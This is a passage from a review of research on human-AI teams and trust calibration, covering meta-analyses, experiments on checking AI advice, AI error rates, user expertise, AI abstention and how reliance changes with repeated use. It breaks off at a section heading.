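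g ≈ (average score of the human-AI team − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

A slight correction then adjusts for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.27 means the team scored 2.7 points lower than the comparison.

In October 2026 the same researchers published a second analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents find the papers and extract the numbers. It covers only generative AI and shares almost no experiments with the first analysis, so it is closer to a repetition than an extension.

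| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems studied | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 (1,955 results, 420 papers) |
| Team against the better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 (171 results, 54 experiments) |

Both analyses found that people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI. Few experiments in the newer analysis tested the AI alone, so it has far less evidence for the second comparison than its total suggests. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger gains over people alone, so the estimated gain of 0.53 may be somewhat too high.

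In the 2024 analysis, human-AI teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone on decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). They did slightly better than either alone on creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image (g = 0.19), but with only 34 results this gain could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

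The results behind these averages vary greatly. A standard measure of this heterogeneity, I², estimates the share of variation that comes from real differences between experiments rather than chance. It was 97.7% for the comparison with the better of the two in 2024, and 93.8% in 2026. An average of such varied results is a poor guide to how any one product will affect its users.

Both analyses also measure performance, which is not the same as calibration. One experiment in the 2024 analysis asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Someone who accepted the AI's answer in a random 78% of cases and kept their own answer in the rest would also reach 69%. A team can therefore do much better than people alone even if the people cannot tell which advice is good.

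In the 2024 results, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to performance. In the 2026 results, experiments in which the AI explained its answers showed larger gains over people alone than those without explanations (p = 0.002). Explanations from generative AI may be more useful than the older kind, or they may just lead people to accept more advice from an AI that performs better than they do. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory because they tested each feature separately, did not correct for the number of tests, and could not rule out that experiments with explanations differed in other ways.

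Dividing the task between the person and the AI was also associated with better team performance on both comparisons. Most experiments on trust instead have each of them answer the whole question.

The broad labels "decision" and "creation" explain less about why an intervention works than four narrower properties of the task: whether the user can check the answer, how much time and effort checking takes, whether the user or the AI is better at the task, and how often the AI is wrong.

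### Whether the user can check the answer

Some questions are hard to answer, but their answers are easy to check. Solving a sudoku may take half an hour, but anyone can confirm that no digit repeats in a row, column or box of the finished grid. Users cannot check other answers however long they spend, such as a prediction of what traffic will be like in two weeks.

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, varied this property while keeping the effort each question required about the same. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each one described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested a profession, and half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the suggestion.

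The researchers measured difficulty by how far people without the AI disagreed with one another. If a is the share who chose the most popular of the five professions, then

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

This measure is 0 if everyone chooses the same profession and 1 if people spread evenly over all five. For the biographies with wrong advice, it ranged from 0.1, where 92% of people agreed, to 0.66, where 47% did.

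Highlights made people less likely to accept wrong advice on easy biographies. The benefit shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies people with highlights accepted slightly more wrong advice than people without them. If a biography mentions operating theatres and the AI suggests "teacher", a user can tell from the highlighted words that the AI relied on the wrong detail. When a biography could describe either a physician or a professor of medicine, the highlights don't help her check the suggestion.

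The evidence is only suggestive, since just 14 biographies came with wrong advice. The change with difficulty was significant for agreement with the AI but not for accuracy. The paper's title is also too broad, because a user can verify a sudoku solution without having known it beforehand. These users had to know the answer to verify the AI's advice because highlighted words are weak evidence.

### What a check costs

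In the maze experiments, people could have checked every wrong answer, but they caught more of them when a highlighted path made checking quick. The format of the help also affects how much effort checking takes, which may be why students gained so little from written explanations of the picture puzzles.

Opening the right source is only part of checking advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, on software that warns clinicians about unsafe prescriptions, notes that people who look up drug references more often make fewer mistakes caused by following wrong advice. But it also describes people who had called up enough information to see that the software was wrong and followed it anyway. An interface that measures care by counting clicks on a source would classify these people as careful.

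### Who is better at the task

In the 2024 meta-analysis, the benefit of combining people with AI depended most strongly on which performed better alone. Teams beat both the person and the AI when the person was better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

The experiment with fake hotel reviews also had people identify birds in photographs, using the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy.

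| | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If people had accepted the AI's advice at random, their score on the bird task would have been between 73% and 81%. The actual score was outside that range, so people must have followed the AI more readily when it was right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust their own answer.

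A habit of sticking with one's own answer would also explain part of the pattern, because people who do this give up much more accuracy when the AI is better at the task than they are. Suppose people accept only 30% of the AI's advice, whatever its quality. They would score about 79% on the birds, two points below their unaided level, and about 60% on the hotel reviews, 13 points below the AI.

The tasks also differ in how easy they are to check. A person can compare a bird with the features she knows, while a well-written fake review may contain no sign that it is fake. Skill and ease of checking often go together, so a meta-analysis cannot separate their effects.

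Teams of people and AI can also gain when neither is clearly better, provided they fail on different questions. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, expert trivia players with AI teammates did better than either the players or the AI did alone. The organisers had commissioned questions on which people and AI would have different weaknesses, which made a gain more likely. In 5.5% of cases, a team reached the right answer after its own first answer and the AI's suggestions were all wrong, which it could not have done just by choosing between them.

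The user's skill relative to the AI's determines whether accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice is the worse mistake. Users who are better than the AI mainly need protection from bad advice, which a forcing function or a warning may provide. But the same intervention may also encourage users to reject good advice, which does more harm to those who are worse than the AI. As models improve, more users will be in this position.

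### How often the AI is wrong

In most of the experiments described so far, the AI was wrong on between a quarter and a half of the questions: a quarter in meal planning, a third in trip planning, and half in the medical experiments. Researchers use high error rates so that each participant sees enough errors to show how she handles wrong advice. If the AI erred on 5% of questions, a participant who answered 20 would see about one error. But current systems often err less than the experimental ones, and rare errors may be harder to catch.

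*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a visual search task. Participants looked for a perfect letter T among similar shapes in 120 cloudy images, while a simulated AI drew a box around anything it identified as a T. One of the five experiments varied the AI's accuracy from 50% to 95%. When the AI was very accurate, people became less likely to notice its errors. They also missed more errors when the AI had overlooked a T than when it had boxed the wrong shape. After an omission, the user has to search the whole image instead of checking a marked spot.

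Paying less attention to an accurate AI can be sensible. By the earlier calculation, a check that is worth 10 cents when the AI is right 80% of the time is worth one cent when it is right 98% of the time. A user who stops checking at that point has judged the AI's overall accuracy well but will miss nearly all of its mistakes.

People may use an accurate AI too little. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research in which people relied more on automation as it became more reliable, but by less than the improvement warranted. An experiment by Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, shows a similar pattern. The 577 participants watched an AI attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors. They then bid to use it on new diagrams, each of which would earn them 50 cents if successful.

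| Errors seen in ten diagrams | Average bid | Value of a try at that success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| Three | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| Five | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column multiplies the 50-cent reward by the success rate that participants had seen. Between one error and five, this value falls by 44%, but the bids fell by only 22%. Participants had to write their own instructions for the AI, which gave them reason to bid below the full value in every group, but this does not explain why the gap between value and bid was widest for the best AI. The bids did not measurably depend on whether the errors came on simple or complex diagrams.

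These findings are compatible, because a user can consult an accurate AI too rarely and still overlook its errors when she does use it.

The final work can contain fewer errors even when each error is harder to spot. If an AI's error rate falls from 30% to 5%, and the share of errors that users catch falls from a half to a third, the number they miss drops from 15 per hundred answers to about three. But users will be less prepared for the remaining errors, which matters most where a single error can do serious harm.

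An intervention also has to work better to be useful when the AI rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a user answering two-option questions rejects 40% of wrong advice and only 5% of right advice, which is better judgment than most experiments have found. If the AI is right in 60 of 100 disagreements, then compared with accepting everything, she gains 16 correct answers by rejecting wrong advice and loses three by rejecting right advice. If it is right in 90, she gains four and loses four or five. An intervention that taught her to judge this well would look successful in the laboratory but give her no net benefit with the more accurate AI.

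An AI that errs often can still help people who do poorly without it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that an aid less than about 70–75% reliable may leave people worse off than no aid, and many experiments on AI advice use AIs below that threshold. But any such threshold must depend on how well people do alone. The students with the picture puzzles were right only 25% of the time on their own, and they more than doubled their score with an AI that was right 60% of the time.

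Reviewers may see many errors even when the AI's overall error rate is low, because some systems settle the cases where the AI is confident and pass only the doubtful ones to people. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), such a system sent people 122 test questions, and the AI was wrong on 76 of them (62%). Showing people the AI's two most likely answers made them much more accurate on the questions it had got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on the ones it had got wrong. An experiment where the AI is wrong on half the questions is closer to this kind of review than one where it is wrong on 5%.

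## How users differ in their response

The same advice on the same task can help one person and mislead another. Experience is the most obvious trait to examine. An experienced doctor may notice an error that a trainee accepts, but she may also reject good advice that the trainee would have followed. If researchers could predict whom an intervention would help, they could explain some of the conflicting results and offer each user the help that suits her.

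### Experience and wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI. For each one, it suggested a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. The suggestions were right on the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong on 12 of the other 40.

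| Radiologists | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience seems to have given some protection, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the AI's suggestion was wrong. That group had only five people, so its figures are rough. The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher.

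The researchers acknowledged that they had no comparison with reading without AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging, a radiology news site, so the accuracy figures for right suggestions do not show how well the radiologists read mammograms alone. The drop in accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% therefore combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. The very experienced radiologists may have resisted wrong suggestions because they were better readers, or because they paid less attention to the AI. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats evidence from simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses rather than proof.

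A smaller experiment did include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans. Some scans came with AI markings of aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 63% of the time without the AI but only 23% of the time with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. The three groups did about equally well without the AI, so the difference here seems to come from how they responded to its mistakes, though each percentage is based on only 30 ratings.

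### Whether experience predicts who benefits

Someone who resists wrong advice does not necessarily gain more from an AI overall. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists’ Performance?* describes a larger study of overall benefit, conducted by researchers at Harvard, MIT and Stanford. The study had 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI and estimate the probability of each of 15 findings. The researchers measured how far each estimate was from the reference answer, on a scale of 0 to 100, and how much the AI reduced this error.

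The AI's effect ranged from making one radiologist's average error 1.3 points larger to making another's 1.4 points smaller. For comparison, radiologists' average errors without the AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The researchers then tested how well they could predict these differences in 136 of the radiologists:

| How the researchers divided the radiologists | Average improvement, group expected to gain more | Average improvement, group expected to gain less |
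|---|---|---|
| By how much the AI had actually helped them | 0.47 points | −0.36 points |
| By a prediction from their experience | 0.07 points | 0.09 points |

The top row shows what a perfect predictor would have achieved. The prediction in the bottom row, based on years in practice, specialisation in chest imaging and experience with AI tools, was useless.

Radiologists' skill did not reliably predict how much they benefited from AI assistance either. Those who did badly alone seemed to benefit most when the researchers measured skill and benefit on the same X-rays, but regression to the mean can produce this pattern, as it may have done in He and colleagues' tutorial experiment. The link between skill and benefit was no longer statistically significant when the researchers measured each on a different set of X-rays.

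Küper and colleagues found that AI help raised dermatologists' accuracy by 0.7 points among those with up to five years of experience and by 1.1 points among the rest, which was not a measurable difference. More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less, which led them to follow it very slightly less. Ten more years of experience lowered the weight of advice by about 0.01 through reduced trust. Need for cognition, interest in technology and a sense of control over technology did not predict how much dermatologists followed the AI.

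### Following more advice, right and wrong

The mammography and chest X-ray results are compatible if less experienced users both gain more from right advice and lose more from wrong advice. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern when comparing 47 trained tutors with 48 online crowd workers. Participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by recognising effort instead of just saying "good job". They judged 20 cases alone and 80 with an AI that was right 80% of the time. The AI's advice came in four versions with different explanations, and the table averages the results across all four.

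| | Tutors alone | Tutors with AI | Crowd workers alone | Crowd workers with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on cases the AI got right | 25.1% | 18.1% | 22.3% | 10.8% |
| Errors on cases the AI got wrong | 51.6% | 69.6% | 53.6% | 79.6% |
| All cases judged correctly | 69.6% | 71.6% | 71.4% | 75.5% |

The AI reduced the tutors' errors by 7 points and the crowd workers' by 11.5 when it was right, but increased the tutors' errors by 18 points and the crowd workers' by 26 when it was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, errors fell overall by about two points for the tutors and four for the crowd workers. If it had been right only half the time and people had responded in the same way, errors would have risen by between five and six points for the tutors and about seven for the crowd workers.

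Chen and colleagues describe a paradox in which experts do worse because they override correct advice, but the evidence for it is weak. The experts were tutors who, without the AI, were no more accurate than the crowd workers, so their expertise was mainly a matter of having had the training. The tutors were also 17 years younger on average, and the difference in how much the AI improved each group's accuracy was not statistically significant. If the tutors did trust their own judgment more, it may have been because they thought of themselves as experts.

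### The same explanation, different reactions

People with similar jobs can also react differently to the same help. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians, nine of whom perform ultrasound scans for a living, to estimate the age of a fetus by eye from ultrasound images. Clinicians don't normally learn to do it this way. They worked first alone, then with an AI's estimate, and finally with an explanation that compared parts of the image with images the AI had learned from.

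The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the AI's estimate and to 14.3 when an explanation was added, though the second drop could have been due to chance. Average agreement with the AI rose only from 70% to 73% with the explanation, but one clinician's agreement rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Two clinicians agreed with the AI every time, with or without explanations. Some clinicians' estimates became more accurate with the explanations, and others' became less accurate.

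Clinicians who improved tended to say afterwards that the explanations had been helpful. Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age, clinical experience or opinions about AI, predicted who would improve. But with only ten people, a trait would need a correlation of at least 0.63 with improvement to be statistically significant, so the study would probably have missed a moderately good predictor. Improvement may also be a poor measure of how well a clinician understood the explanations. The AI's average error was only 9.4 days, so clinicians would probably have improved even if the explanations had merely persuaded them to agree with it more often.

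### When an AI sometimes declines to advise

Some developers design AI systems to withhold advice when it might be unreliable. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes people more willing to take the advice they do get. Each of the 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice.

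One group received AI advice on every decision, while the other saw "No advice available" on two decisions in the middle of the experiment. The researchers had told this second group that the AI would advise when its input was judged beneficial, but they had picked the two decisions at random. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

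| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw themselves as experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% | +15.1 points |
| Did not (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% | −5.3 points |
| Everyone, weighted by group size | 64.5% | 64.4% | −0.1 points |

The "experts" were the quarter of participants who rated their own financial skills highest. The effect on them differed significantly from the effect on everyone else, though the drop among the others could have been due to chance. Participants' actual accuracy did not change the effect, so it seems to have depended on how they saw themselves.

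Experts whose AI always advised accepted its advice less often as the experiment went on. On decisions they had first got wrong, their acceptance fell from 57% to 41%, while acceptance rose from 61% to 67% among experts whose AI sometimes declined to advise. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident users get tired of weighing advice against their own opinion, and that occasional breaks from advice gave them a rest. Experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes declined than when it always advised (2.1 versus 2.6 on a five-point scale), while other participants reported the same effort either way.

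But reduced effort accounts for only 2.3 points of the experts' rise in acceptance, according to the researchers' own analysis. They conclude that it explains the effect because almost nothing remained after they controlled for it. This does not follow, because they assumed that any remaining effect was the same for experts and non-experts. Opposite effects in the two groups would have cancelled out.

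Another possible explanation is that confident people resented pointless corrections. Where the AI stayed silent for one group, it recommended the alternative good option to the other group, even if they had already chosen well. There was no detected link between how often the AI disagreed with experts and how often they later accepted its advice, but this is weak evidence against the explanation because there were so few experts.

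The experiment also cannot show whether the silences improved trust calibration, because the AI's advice was always sound. Experts who accepted more of it could only do better or stay the same. With an AI that makes mistakes, the same change in behaviour might lead them to accept more wrong advice.

### Risk messages, AI literacy and need for cognition

Zhou and colleagues also looked for differences between users in their experiment on health chatbots. Detailed risk messages lowered trust more than a generic disclaimer did, but they did not make people more confident, on average, about when to rely on a chatbot.

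The effects depended on AI literacy, which the researchers measured with two factual questions about language models. The published averages and coefficients allow rough estimates of the change for each score, on five-point scales:

| AI literacy questions answered correctly | Change in trust | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| One | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Both | −0.1 | +0.3 |

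Average confidence changed only slightly, apparently because it fell among people who knew little about AI and rose among those who knew more. The fall may have been an improvement, since among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew least about AI trusted chatbots most and felt surest about when to use them.

Need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, also mattered. People with less of it lost more confidence after reading the messages, and in the meal-planning experiment, people with more of it seemed to gain more from being made to think. But the trait did not predict the dermatologists' reliance, so it is not a dependable guide to how users will respond.

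Zhou and colleagues report ten tests of whether a trait changed an effect, and three were statistically significant. Their description of the methods, however, mentions 15. If no trait mattered and the tests were independent, the chance of three or more significant results would be about 1% with ten tests and 4% with 15. It is unlikely that all three results are flukes, but any one of them could be. Only the link between AI literacy and confidence (p = 0.001) would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The researchers call these analyses exploratory and chose their sample size to detect average effects.

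### How opposite effects average to zero

The abstention experiment shows how an average can hide opposite effects. If a share q of users experience an effect e₁ and the rest experience an effect e₂, then

average effect = q × e₁ + (1 − q) × e₂

Suppose an intervention raises accuracy by 14 points for confident users and lowers it by 6 points for everyone else. The average effect found in an experiment would then depend on the share of confident users among the participants.

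| Confident users in the sample | Calculation | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 × 14 − 0.2 × 6 | +10 points |
| 30% | 0.3 × 14 − 0.7 × 6 | 0 points |
| 10% | 0.1 × 14 − 0.9 × 6 | −4 points |

The same intervention could appear to help users in a study of mostly professionals and harm them in a study of mostly beginners. In a mixed sample, these effects could average out to nothing, even though the intervention affected every participant. This could explain some of the conflicting results on trust calibration.

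An intervention can have an average effect of zero because it affects two groups of users in opposite ways or because it affects no one. The tutorial studied by He and colleagues could be either case. To find out which, researchers have to measure the effect in each group and test whether the two effects differ.

### Why most experiments are too small to tell

That test needs a lot of people. Suppose N participants are split equally between an intervention and a control group, and their scores have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary by chance from one experiment to the next, is

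standard error of the average effect = 2σ ÷ √N

If two kinds of user are equally common, each one's effect comes from only half the participants, and the chance errors in both estimates add up. The result is

standard error of the difference between the two effects = 4σ ÷ √N

This is twice as large, and halving a standard error takes four times as many people. For a single decision that each participant gets right or wrong, σ is at most 50 points. Using that figure, an estimate has to be at least this large to be statistically significant:

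| Participants | Average effect | Difference between two kinds of user |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 points | 39 points |
| 400 | 10 points | 20 points |
| 1,600 | 5 points | 10 points |

Researchers can improve these figures by having each participant make several decisions, but the figures get worse when one kind of user is rarer than the other, as the self-rated experts were. Even the abstention experiment, with 455 people and two scored decisions each, was only just large enough to detect the difference of about 20 points that it found. When an experiment is barely large enough, estimates that reach significance tend to be too large, since smaller ones would have missed the threshold.

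Small experiments can miss real differences between users. They can also show differences that do not exist, because when researchers test many traits, some will appear to matter by chance.

### Fitting the intervention to the person

Wolczynski and colleagues propose asking new users to rate their own expertise on a short scale, then adjusting how often the AI gives advice. This would take few resources. On their figures, overall acceptance would be about 4 points higher if the AI sometimes declined to advise self-rated experts but always advised everyone else than if it always advised everyone. The estimate is probably optimistic because it comes from the same people in whom the researchers found the pattern.

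The gain shrinks quickly if the questionnaire is a poor predictor. Suppose an intervention raises accuracy by 8 points for half of users and lowers it by 8 points for the other half. A perfect questionnaire would let a designer give the intervention only to the people it helps, which would raise average accuracy across all users by 4 points. A questionnaire that sorted 60% of people correctly would raise it by only 0.8 points. A prediction based on experience would have achieved nothing for the radiologists reading chest X-rays.

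That study recommends the more direct method of testing each radiologist with and without the AI on realistic cases. This could work, but it takes many cases. In the example above, suppose each user answers 50 yes-or-no questions with the intervention and 50 without it, and gets about 70% of them right. Chance would still put about one user in five in the wrong group, and average accuracy would rise by about 2.5 points instead of 4. A hospital may have enough past cases with confirmed diagnoses to do this. The company behind a general chatbot usually does not know which answers were right, and users are unlikely to take a 100-question test before using the chatbot.

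Designers could instead let people try an intervention and decide whether to keep it. The ultrasound study gives this some support, since clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to have improved. But in Palod and colleagues' experiment with exam problems, people judged fewer answers correctly when they found the AI's reasoning helpful. Users may be able to tell which explanations suit them but fail to notice when one is misleading them.

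In the chest X-ray study, the size of the AI's error predicted its effect much better than anything about the radiologist. When the AI's estimate was within 20 points of the reference answer, it reduced radiologists' errors by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, it increased their errors by 17 points. Users can't know the size of the AI's error in advance, but a confidence score that tracks it could show any user which cases need a closer look. For now, designers would probably gain more by fitting an intervention to the case than to the person.

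## How reliance changes with repeated use

A person's response to an AI changes with experience. Someone who reads a warning carefully on her first day may ignore it by her fiftieth, and someone who makes little use of confidence scores at first may learn to read them. Most experiments last a single session, so they measure how people respond to a system they have just started using.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that help people make decisions. Only 51 addressed how behaviour changes with repeated use. They propose splitting the effect of this help into two parts. The immediate effect is the change when a person gets help for the first time. The habituation effect is the difference, at the same point in the trial, between someone who has had help all along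 and someone getting it for the first time.

effect after repeated use = immediate effect + habituation effect

The long-term effect of an intervention such as a warning is likewise its initial effect plus any change that comes with familiarity. If a warning raises accuracy by 6 points when users first see it, and familiarity removes 5 of those points, long-term users gain only one. A one-session experiment would show a gain of about 6 points. To separate the two effects, researchers need to start some people at once and others later, then compare newcomers with experienced users at the same point in time.

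### Five confident mistakes

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used a betting game to track trust from one question to the next. Each of the 297 participants saw about 60 answers from a simulated AI. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could know the answers, and the AI's confidence score was the main clue. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned the result.

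The AI was normally right 70% of the time, with confidence scores of 45–85% on right answers and 20–55% on wrong ones. For one group, however, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong and had confidence scores of 70–100%. Afterwards, this group bet about 5 cents per question, compared with 7 cents in a control group that saw no such errors. Other groups saw between one and nine high-confidence errors.

| Confident errors | Earned per question afterwards | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Judgments correct, up to question 40 | Judgments correct, after question 40 |
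|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 cents | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% | 92% |
| One | 4.8 cents | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 87% | 88% |
| Three | 5.0 cents | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents | 84% | 82% |
| Five | 4.0 cents | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 86% | 90% |
| Seven | 3.7 cents | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents | 80% | 86% |
| Nine | 2.9 cents | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 72% | 84% |

By the last 20 questions, people who had seen five confident errors had relearned how to read the AI's confidence score. They judged the AI's answers almost as well as the control group did, but still bet 1.5 cents less. Because participants could also bet that the AI was wrong, a small bet reflects doubt about their own reading of the score more than distrust of the AI.

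Confident errors in one subject also lowered bets on the other. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. Low confidence scores on correct answers also reduced bets, though less than confident errors did.

"Slow recovery" here means a few minutes, because the average session lasted less than seven. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that the longer gaps between uses in ordinary life might weaken the reaction. Ordinary users also have reasons to forgive an AI that players of the betting game lacked, since the game's AI only offered clues for the next bet. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an ethnographic study, reports that people's sense of being able to do more influenced their further use more than errors did.

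### Beliefs that stay where they are

People may also fail to learn from seeing how well an AI performs. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people worked through ten questions in each of three tasks with the same simulated AI. The AI was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the questions about pictures. For each question, participants chose whether to let the AI answer. They then learned whether it was right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time.

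The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a belief in the light of evidence:

new estimate = (S × first estimate + right answers seen) ÷ (S + all answers seen)

S is the number of past answers the user's first estimate counts as. If a user starts at 70% with an S of 10 and sees one wrong answer, her new estimate should be 7 ÷ 11, or 64%. On average, participants changed their estimates about half as much as the rule required. They also carried beliefs between tasks. An estimate 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted one about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Some carry-over is reasonable when the AI is the same, but here its accuracy on one task was a poor guide to its accuracy on the next.

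*The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis of the data by the same researchers, found that the average response overall was 0.49 of the step required by Bayes' rule, but that few people moved about half the step each time. Participants left their estimate unchanged after 67.3% of the answers. When they did change it, their average response was 0.95 of the required step.

Their model therefore has two parts. Let y be 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and let b be the user's estimate beforehand. Leaving out the control variables,

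log odds that the estimate changes = constant + 1.33 × |y − b|

size of the change, if there is one = constant + 0.19 × (y − b)

If a user expects the AI to be right 80% of the time, the gap between her expectation and the outcome is 0.2 after a right answer and 0.8 after a wrong one. Her odds of revising her estimate are about 2.2 times as high after the wrong answer. If she revises it, her new estimate will be about 19 points lower than after a right answer.

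The figure of 0.95 covers only the estimates that moved, which leaves out many small changes in belief, so it doesn't show that people learn almost perfectly once they start to revise. Someone who answers only in multiples of ten, for example, will report no change when her belief falls by three points. Rounding is unlikely to explain everything, though, because small changes would eventually add up to one large enough to report. Participants who never revised an estimate in any of the three tasks were on average 29.5 points away from the AI's real accuracy at both the start and end of a task. The others went from 30.5 points away to 21.1, after seeing results that were about equally surprising. Some of those who never revised may have taken in the evidence without bothering to move the slider.

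### Why each failure needs a different remedy

Biswas and colleagues distinguish three ways trust can stay miscalibrated despite feedback. A user may not revise her view of the AI, may revise it too little, or may revise it without changing how she uses the AI. These patterns don't correspond to three types of people, since many participants left their estimates of the AI unchanged in one task but not in another, and neither AI literacy nor need for cognition predicted who would do so.

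A user whose view does not change may not have taken in the feedback, so repeating it is unlikely to help. The researchers suggest presenting it differently, for example as a running total or with a prompt to reflect. A user who revises too little has noticed the evidence but gives it too little weight. The original paper proposes showing her a record, such as eight right answers out of ten, so she doesn't have to tally the results from memory.

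More evidence will not help someone who has already revised her estimate of the AI's accuracy but still uses it as before. She may need a clearer idea of what to do instead, or her behaviour may already be correct. If her estimate falls from 90% to 70%, and she would be right only 60% of the time on her own, she should keep using the AI. The researchers have not yet tested whether matching remedies to failures in this way works.

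### Cues that appear only when needed

An adaptive cue appears only when a user's behaviour suggests that her trust is miscalibrated. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested such cues with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants either let the drone inspect the road or examined a photo themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather, but after the sixth checkpoint a storm reduced its accuracy to 50%. An on-screen gauge always showed the drone's reliability.

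Software cannot observe trust directly, so the rule infers it from choices. It flags a checkpoint when

the user chooses the drone, and the user's own accuracy > the drone's accuracy

The cue appears when the rule flags the current checkpoint and has flagged at least one of the previous two. Suppose a user would be right 75% of the time during the storm. If she chooses the drone, inspects the next photo herself and then chooses the drone again, the cue appears at the third checkpoint. If she inspects two photos herself before returning to the drone, it does not appear. A mirror-image rule could detect undertrust, but the experiment tested only overtrust.

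| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct inspections, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Sound | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |

People without a cue kept using the drone despite the thunder, the poor visibility and the falling gauge. The written message, "This choice might not be a good idea", changed behaviour most. Differences in overall accuracy between the groups could have been due to chance, although the message group was measurably better at telling potholes from clear road. Participants who inspected photos by hand in the storm were right 86% of the time, so even the message group used the drone too much.

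Okamura and Yamada conclude that adaptive cues can work where a continuous display fails. But no group saw the written message all the time, so its wording may have mattered more than its timing. The results also cover only the 116 of 194 participants who completed enough inspections.

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) adapted the AI's help to users' trust, which they rated from 0 to 10 after every question. The AI added an argument for its answer when trust was below 5 and a reason to doubt the answer when trust was above 8. In a test with a real language model and 60 people answering science questions, accuracy when trust was that low or high was 67.8% with the adaptive help and 58.4% without it. In earlier tests with a simulated AI, adaptive explanations generally worked better than explanations shown every time.

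These comparisons are not secure, because the help may have changed who reported low or high trust, and when. A chatbot also cannot ask users to rate their trust after every answer. When the researchers tried to infer trust from past interactions instead, they did poorly at identifying moments of low and high trust.

### The system must know when it is likely to be wrong

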